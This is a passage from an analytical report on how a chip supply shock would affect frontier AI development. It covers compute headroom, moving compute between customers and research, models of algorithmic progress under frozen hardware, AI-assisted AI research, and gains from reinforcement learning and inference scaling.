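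No developer has that many accelerators, even if the network could support them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column compares its central estimates with the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
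|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

Together, the five had under 40% of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and the work of many cloud customers. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from companies like these.

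A better estimate of the headroom starts with a single developer's compute. Epoch expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about seven million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. The table below assumes that no new chips arrive and that OpenAI's largest run is on trend, using two million H100 equivalents for three months. Each cell gives the factor by which the run could grow and how long that would sustain growth of 4.8-fold a year.

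| Accelerators given to the run | Six-month run | Nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the company's total (3.5 million) | 3.5 times; 10 months | 5.3 times; 13 months |
| All of them (7 million) | 7 times; 15 months | 10.5 times; 18 months |

The 18 months in the illustration is therefore about the most that one company could manage alone, and only if it stopped using its chips for anything else. About a year is more plausible. These figures depend heavily on the assumed size of the current run, which OpenAI has not published. If the run were half as large, every figure in the table would rise by about five months.

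### A one-time loss or slower growth

A shock's long-run effect would depend on what happened to chip output afterwards. It could be a level effect, a one-time loss that leaves progress a fixed distance behind its old path, or a growth-rate effect, a lasting slowdown that keeps widening the gap. The table shows both effects on the world's stock of accelerators, with the starting stock set to 1.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
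|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock; the stock triples every year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| No new chips for a year, then tripling again | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Lasting fall in output; the stock grows by half every year | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

After the one-year cutoff, the stock of compute is always a third of what it would have been, which puts it exactly one year behind the path it would have followed. The lasting fall in supply is milder at first because some chips keep arriving, but by the second year it leaves a smaller stock than the cutoff does. By the fourth year, the stock is about two and a half years behind, and each further year adds more than seven months to the gap.

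The cutoff path assumes that the chip industry resumes from where it stopped. If factories instead immediately reached the output they had planned for that date, the stock would reach 7 in the second year and 25 in the third, and the loss would soon be small. They could do this only if the industry had kept building fabs and making tools during the outage.

A blockade of a few months that left Taiwan's fabs intact would have close to a pure level effect. Destroying the fabs would probably also slow growth. Chip output would stay far below trend for the two to five years that RAND estimates rebuilding would take, and the stock of compute would fall further behind throughout. By the time growth returned to normal, the stock would be several years behind.

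The largest training runs would slow later than the stock. In the earlier illustration, headroom is 10 and the stock normally triples each year, so for training compute to grow 4.8-fold a year, the share of the stock a run uses and the run's duration must together rise 1.6-fold a year. Without a shock, the headroom would last almost five years, after which runs could grow only as fast as the stock. A one-year cutoff would use up a factor of 4.8, leaving a factor of only about two. Runs would stay on schedule during the shortage, so someone who looked only at the largest models in that period could easily conclude that it had no effect. They would stay on schedule for about another year and a half after the shortage ended, then slow down more than two years earlier than they would have without the shock. Eventually they would be a full year behind, the same as the stock.

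### Growth was already likely to slow

All of these comparisons assume that compute would otherwise have kept growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because of lead times, the delays between planning a project and deploying the finished model. A developer can rent a few hundred accelerators almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars without evidence of returns, so they fund one step and wait to see whether it earns money before deciding on the next, and these waits get longer as the steps get larger.

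Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times the projected date was about 2035. Epoch also expected developers to keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their existing compute to them. In a supply shock, developers would use up the same room to shift compute into training.

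The slowdown is not yet obvious in the data. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year in late 2026, about as fast as in the previous two years. Epoch thought lead times might lengthen by much less than it had estimated, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the financial limit is getting closer. Epoch estimated in 2026 that yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's accelerators, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if this investment more than doubles every year. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

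If growth was going to slow anyway, a supply shock would reduce compute by less than the trend implies. A one-year cutoff would leave developers with a third of the compute they expected if the stock would otherwise have tripled, but with two-thirds if it would have grown by 50%.

A shock would also make AI companies reach the limit sooner. In one of Epoch's scenarios, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the stock were frozen, they would need that share after one year to keep quadrupling their compute. No rental market could move chips that fast, so growth in their total compute would slow almost immediately, even if their largest training runs kept growing.

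### Moving compute from customers to research

Developers could respond by moving accelerators from serving customers to research. How much research would gain depends on how much compute it already has, and there is little public evidence on this. Epoch infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research had the larger share in 2024. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

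Moving all of that company's compute to capabilities research would multiply its research compute by at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6. The real gain would be smaller, because Larsen and Dean assume that 7% of the company's compute is idle. That includes spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in use, and no company can eliminate all of it. Moving only the compute that serves customers would give a factor of 1.3. A company that already uses half its compute for research could at most double its research compute.

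These gains are modest compared with the industry's usual growth. When training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, it takes two months to grow by a factor of 1.3, three and a half months to grow by a factor of 1.6, and a little over five months to double.

Developers could also expand final training runs by shifting compute within their research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. A company that raised this share from 10% to 50% could spend five times as much on final runs without cutting the compute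 that serves its customers. The gain in computation might be even larger, since final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do.

However, the company would have to run fewer experiments to do this, and experiments are how researchers find better algorithms. Cutting them could make the next model larger but the one after it worse. All three estimates describe companies in 2024 and 2025, and none of the three has a published breakdown for late 2026. Regular audited disclosures would make the estimates much firmer, and *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that companies begin them as soon as possible.

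Dropping customers would be expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Customers pay a large part of such bills. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion at the end of March and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. A developer that stopped serving customers would have to persuade investors to cover the shortfall, and would lose those customers to rivals.

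A partial shift would be easier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand for AI, and Epoch AI says the price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Prices would rise further after a supply shock, so a developer could serve fewer people, charge them more and lose little revenue. It could also move ordinary users to smaller, cheaper models, which Epoch AI expects to happen in a shortage even without a shock. But high prices also make each accelerator more valuable for serving customers, so a company that needed cash might cut research instead. Developers with rich parent companies, such as Google DeepMind, would have more freedom to put research first.

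### Taking compute from others

A developer could gain more compute by buying or renting other companies' accelerators than by reallocating its own. At the end of 2025, about 10 million of the 16 million working H100 equivalents were outside the five leading developers. Some of the largest deals have been between direct competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which was more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

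A shortage would probably lead to more deals like this, since a company with a weak model could earn more by renting out its accelerators than by using them. These deals would concentrate the world's compute without adding to it, so one or two developers could keep growing while others fell behind or gave up training large models. The progress of the most capable models could depend more on this concentration than on the total amount of compute.

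Existing contracts would slow the movement of chips to the highest bidders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term agreements, so the same chips stay with it for years. These agreements would protect OpenAI from being outbid in the first months of a shortage, but other customers' contracts would stop it from taking accelerators that cloud companies had promised to them. Some compute would also be unavailable at almost any price, because Meta and Google earn much of their money by using large numbers of accelerators to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

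A government could override both contracts and prices. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so officials would have only a few owners to deal with. Requisitioning their compute is the most plausible way for one project to reach the 25% share in the illustration. The American government would be far better placed to try this than the Chinese government, since only three of the sites in Liang's count are in China. Engineers would still have to connect dozens of data centres with different kinds of chips. In a war over Taiwan, a training project would also have to compete for those chips with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

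## Would algorithms keep improving without new chips?

A chip supply shock would limit AI companies' compute, but the companies could still look for better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. If this algorithmic progress kept its recent pace during a shortage, it would make up for much of the missing hardware. Researchers disagree about whether it could keep that pace, because they disagree about how much of the progress comes from people's ideas and how much from experiments and ever larger training runs, which need chips.

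### How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much training compute a new method saves. If a model once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a new method reaches the same performance with 10²⁴, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gains accumulated so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a practical version in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). This version measures how much more compute developers would have needed to match a newer model with an older model's algorithms, if they had about three months to adapt them.

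One of the first measurements of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this might understate progress, since it covers only a task that models could already do at the start.

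Many forecasters adopted a faster rate for language models from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives about 3.5-fold a year, while Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's proposed agreement, guessed 20-fold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, revised his own estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He put the rate at about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-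 to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

The range is so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute a model took, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. Ho's 2024 method also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. He accepts that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower. Even estimates that agree may not support each other, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates between three- and fourfold a year, and points out that two describe the cost of training models and the third the cost of running them.

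The most useful comparison for a chip freeze is between models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies two- to fivefold algorithmic progress a year. But OpenAI had far more compute for experiments in 2025 than in 2020, so even this comparison does not show what its researchers would have found without new chips.

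### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They changed one feature at a time in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

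They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformers' advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same years was about 20-fold.

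On this account, developers got more out of old inventions because they kept enlarging their training runs. If runs stopped growing, those extra savings would stop growing too. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues name semiconductor supply chains among the limits that could substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, attributing frontier progress mainly to training compute. In its data, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5.

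The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale is suggestive but thin. The largest model in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million parameters, and the main result extrapolates the curves across several orders of magnitude. The study also covers only the years up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Ho thinks scale matters but doubts that it explains everything, because capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little.

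A freeze would also take time to remove this source of progress. The largest runs could keep growing for about a year on existing chips, and old inventions would keep yielding gains until that growth stopped. A new invention that worked best at large scale would be useful immediately, since developers already train at very large scale. Researchers might also look for different methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers favoured methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and would find better methods for small runs if it stopped growing.

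### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be improvement in training data. Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that new architectures and training methods had begun to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to synthetic data generated by other models.

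Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and data sets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave about 1.6-fold progress a year, roughly half the pace of Ho's 2024 estimate. One reason they give for the gap is that small models miss gains that depend on scale. Private and synthetic data, which they did not test, could also make the industry's pace faster.

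A chip shortage would probably slow improvements in training data less than it would slow gains from scale. People can collect and filter data without a larger training run, and they can test much of it on small models. But repeatedly filtering the same web pages has limited returns, and generating synthetic data takes inference compute. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb lower-quality text.

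### What happens if experiment compute stops growing

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI by assuming that experiment compute is the main input:

*dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ*

- *A* is the quality of algorithms, measured by how many times less compute they need than the algorithms of some starting date. *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
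- *E* is experiment compute, the compute that developers spend on trying out research ideas.
- *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra compute helps. If λ is 1, twice the compute gives twice the progress. If it is lower, some of the extra experiments duplicate each other.
- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage improvement that the same research produces.

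When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. In this model, algorithms improve quickly because experiment compute grows quickly.

Now suppose that a shock freezes *E*. Then *k·E^λ* is a constant, and moving the *A* terms to one side gives *A^(β−1) dA = k·E^λ dt*. Set *A* to 1 on the day of the freeze and call its growth rate on that day *g*. Integrating both sides gives:

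*A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)*

If algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze began, *g* is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. With β = 1 the formula becomes 1 + *gt*, so algorithms improve by the same absolute amount every year instead of multiplying. After three years they are 1 + 1.25 × 3, or about 4.8 times as good as when the freeze began. On the old trend they would have been 3.5³, or about 43 times as good. The table shows how the result depends on β.

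| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Months of normal progress made in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder to find) | 3.5 times | 12 times | 43 times | 36 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 5.1 times | 8.3 times | 20 |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 4.8 times | 15 |
| 2 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 10 |

Progress continues in all of these cases, and the loss in the first year is modest unless β is high. With β = 1, algorithms still improve 2.3-fold in the first year, but only by about 36% in the third.

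Nobody has measured β for AI research precisely, but past growth allows a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes λ/β about 1. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, so β would also be at most about 1, and a 4.8-fold gain would be near the bottom of the plausible range. If Ho is right that algorithms improve tenfold a year, λ/β is about 2 and β is at most about 0.5. Algorithms would then become about 20 times better in three frozen years, which is still only about 16 months of progress at the tenfold rate. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, so that part of the past improvement came from larger training runs, then research itself produced less of it and these calculations are too optimistic.

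Developers would also choose how much compute to give to experiments. With λ and β both 1, doubling that compute on the day of the freeze would raise the three-year improvement in algorithms from 4.8-fold to 8.5-fold. But a company might instead raise the share of research compute that goes to final training runs from 10% to 50%, which would cut the share for experiments from 90% to 50%. Algorithms would then improve only 3.1-fold in three years. Because final runs would also be five times larger, effective compute would grow about 15-fold, compared with 4.8-fold if the split stayed the same.

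### Can researchers replace experiments?

The equation includes experiments but not researchers, which people who expect software to improve rapidly on fixed hardware think is a mistake. A good researcher can choose experiments carefully, test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. If AI systems could do this work too, better algorithms would allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

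Models of such an explosion usually hold hardware fixed, so they also apply to a chip shock. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, and work out when algorithmic progress would then accelerate without new chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace research compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier in percentage terms, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

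They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so a company that could easily swap one for the other should have used much more compute per researcher. The first version of the estimate counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

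These data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in the second version, and they acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. In the first version, calculating compute prices another way lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

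If algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, a freeze might slow it less than the loss of compute suggests. In normal years, developers need more research compute just to keep testing ideas at the scale of their growing models. If their largest training runs stopped growing too, the compute needed for a large experiment would stop rising, and the same chips could run as many as before. If developers enlarged those training runs during the freeze, each experiment would again need more compute.

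Small experiments are an imperfect substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas look unpromising at small scale but work at large scale. For example, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

A middle position is that labour and compute each contribute a fixed share. Whitfill and colleagues sketch this by replacing *E* with *E^(1−α) · L^α*, where *L* is research labour and α (alpha) is its weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, uses a weight of 0.7 for research in general, because about 70% of American spending on research and development goes on labour. AI research relies more on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries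 make up about a third of the cost of training a model. In a July 2026 note, METR guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of AI research, which corresponds to an intermediate weight of about 0.55.

This weight matters a lot once experiment compute stops growing. Suppose λ/β is 1 and effective research labour, counting both people and AI systems, triples every year. In the long run, algorithms would improve about 2.2-fold a year with Forethought's weight, 1.8-fold with METR's and 1.4-fold with a weight of one-third. All three rates are slower than the 3.5-fold rate before the freeze, but none falls towards zero. However, it would be difficult to keep tripling labour without new chips to run the AI systems.

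Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) concluded that a shortage of data would slow the loop but probably not stop it from accelerating. A chip shock would restrict a different input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the shock scenario, since it models automated researchers running on a fixed stock of chips. In that model, better software allows more of them to run and also shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it cannot show whether those limits would stop the loop.

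### AI systems that do AI research

AI already does a large amount of research work. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* reported that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. Until June, they had used less agent time than human time. The average number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks.

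More activity does not speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic reported that the code each of its engineers added per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Yet in its published assessment of its Mythos model, Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" twofold, as METR notes. That figure excludes gains from extra compute, so it is closer to the speed-up that AI help alone would give during a freeze.

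Even doubling research speed would not restore the old trend during a freeze. With λ and β both 1, it has the same effect as doubling experiment compute, making algorithms 8.5 times better in three years instead of 4.8. To match the old trend's 43-fold improvement, research effort would have to grow 3.5-fold every year to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. AI's research ability would have to improve at that rate on the same chips.

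Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether algorithms could keep improving without new chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Algorithms that are about 2.7 times better add roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. If each point made AI research about 15% more productive, those 6.5 points would make it around 2.7 times as productive, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. If each point raised productivity by more than that 15%, progress would accelerate even with no growth in compute or human labour.

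The best recent estimate is that each additional ECI point raises productivity by about 9%. It is based on reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive in 2026. AI had little clear effect on their work in February 2025, and ECI scores had risen 16 points since then. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls it very unlikely that AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

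These percentages can go into the frozen-compute formula as a lower effective β, because a self-improvement loop partly offsets the growing difficulty of research. At 9% per point, β falls from 1 to about 0.44, and algorithms become about nine times better in three years. At 2 to 4%, they become five to six times better. Even nine times is far below 43, and it assumes that AI speeds up all research as much as engineers say it speeds up their own work.

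Naam (2026) is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that it will remain too weak to do so, because each new generation of models seems to help researchers more than the last. If the gain per point rose from 9% to above 15% during a shortage, algorithmic progress could speed up even without new chips.

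A freeze would make that harder, because AI agents that do research run on the same chips as other AI work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, it could continue that growth only by taking chips from experiments, training or customers. More efficient algorithms would let the company run more agents on the chips it had, but the extra agents may soon run out of useful things to do. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find more.

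On current evidence, AI would probably continue to speed up algorithmic progress during a freeze, but the speed-up would not keep growing as fast as it has in 2026. After three years without new chips, algorithms would probably be three to ten times better, closer to three if much of the past progress depended on scale, and closer to ten if AI research continues to become more useful. A self-sustaining acceleration would push the improvement above this range, but companies have not published the data on experiment compute and AI labour that would show how close they are to one.

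## What could post-training and longer reasoning add on fixed hardware?

A developer short of chips can improve an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the AI industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining. Developers can also use more compute for each answer from a finished model, which researchers call inference scaling. Both methods need chips, though, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would have to take them from other work.

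### How reinforcement learning improves a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the main source of recent gains from post-training. It repeats three steps, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times. Khatri and colleagues used 48 maths problems per batch, with 16 attempts at each and about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that models read and write.)
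2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on a piece of code.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

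Generating the attempts is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes RL achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. Scoring takes little compute when a simple program can do it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that scoring takes more inference if another model has to judge the reasoning.

In a shortage, RL would have one practical advantage over pretraining, which is that a developer could generate the model's attempts in scattered data centres with slow connections, perhaps on chips that serve customers at busier times of day. Only the site that updates the weights would need the fastest connections.

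### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance rises with RL compute. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a small model with 8 billion parameters. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

*R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)*

Here *R(C)* is the share of test problems the model solves after *C* units of RL compute, *R₀* is the share it solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* at 2, close to the value for their best method, doubling compute from *M* raises the gain from 50% to 80% of what is possible. A second doubling raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%.

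That ceiling applies to one model, training method and set of problems. A different method, longer answers or a larger model can raise it. A larger Llama 4 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models trained on human chess games and then improved with RL. It found that more pretraining kept helping when models had many attempts at a problem. If a shortage prevented developers from pretraining larger models, RL might eventually reach the limits of the old ones.

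It is hard to tell how close those limits are. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with one that has no ceiling, where each tenfold rise in compute brings the same gain, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. Predictions for runs up to about twice as large were reliable in maths but less so in coding and planning. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a frontier run ten times larger would bring a large gain or almost none.

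RL compute initially grew quickly because it started from a small base. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, released four months earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, took about 20% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for a related model, R1-Zero. Epoch expected RL to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as total training compute. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

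In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that when RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also estimates that tenfold more RL improves a model only as much as letting it reason for three times as long, and that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, such as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

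These estimates rely heavily on a few OpenAI charts, including one without numbers on its compute axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that RL methods have probably improved a lot since then, and that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of extra reasoning.

Ord predicted in October 2025 that cheap RL scaling had perhaps one more tenfold increase left. Progress has remained rapid since. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),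 the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But developers also gained much more compute in that year, so the trend does not show what RL could do without new chips.

### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest form of inference scaling is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out more intermediate steps, checks them and corrects mistakes before it answers. An agent can do the same over a long task by running code, reading the errors and trying again. Compute rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens.

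Developers can also run many separate attempts and choose the best. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten attempts use ten times as much compute as one, and the user benefits only if something can pick out the right answer. Mathematical proofs and programs with good tests are much easier to check than medical advice or research plans.

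A third approach divides the task among a team of agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on 200 tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not see. A lead agent handed out the work and combined the results. Teams of equally strong agents beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

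Much of that extra spending was unnecessary. A strong lead agent with cheap models to help it plan got 47.5% of the full team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. When the cheap models wrote the code instead, the team did worse than the lead working alone. Planning helped most because the agents first had to discover how the hidden program behaved. Help with writing the code was more useful on another test that supplied the program's structure.

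### How much extra inference helps

The returns vary greatly between tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. Each model had five runs per task under each condition and could submit repeated answers. The table shows the average gain over the upper end of the usual budget.

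| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
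| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

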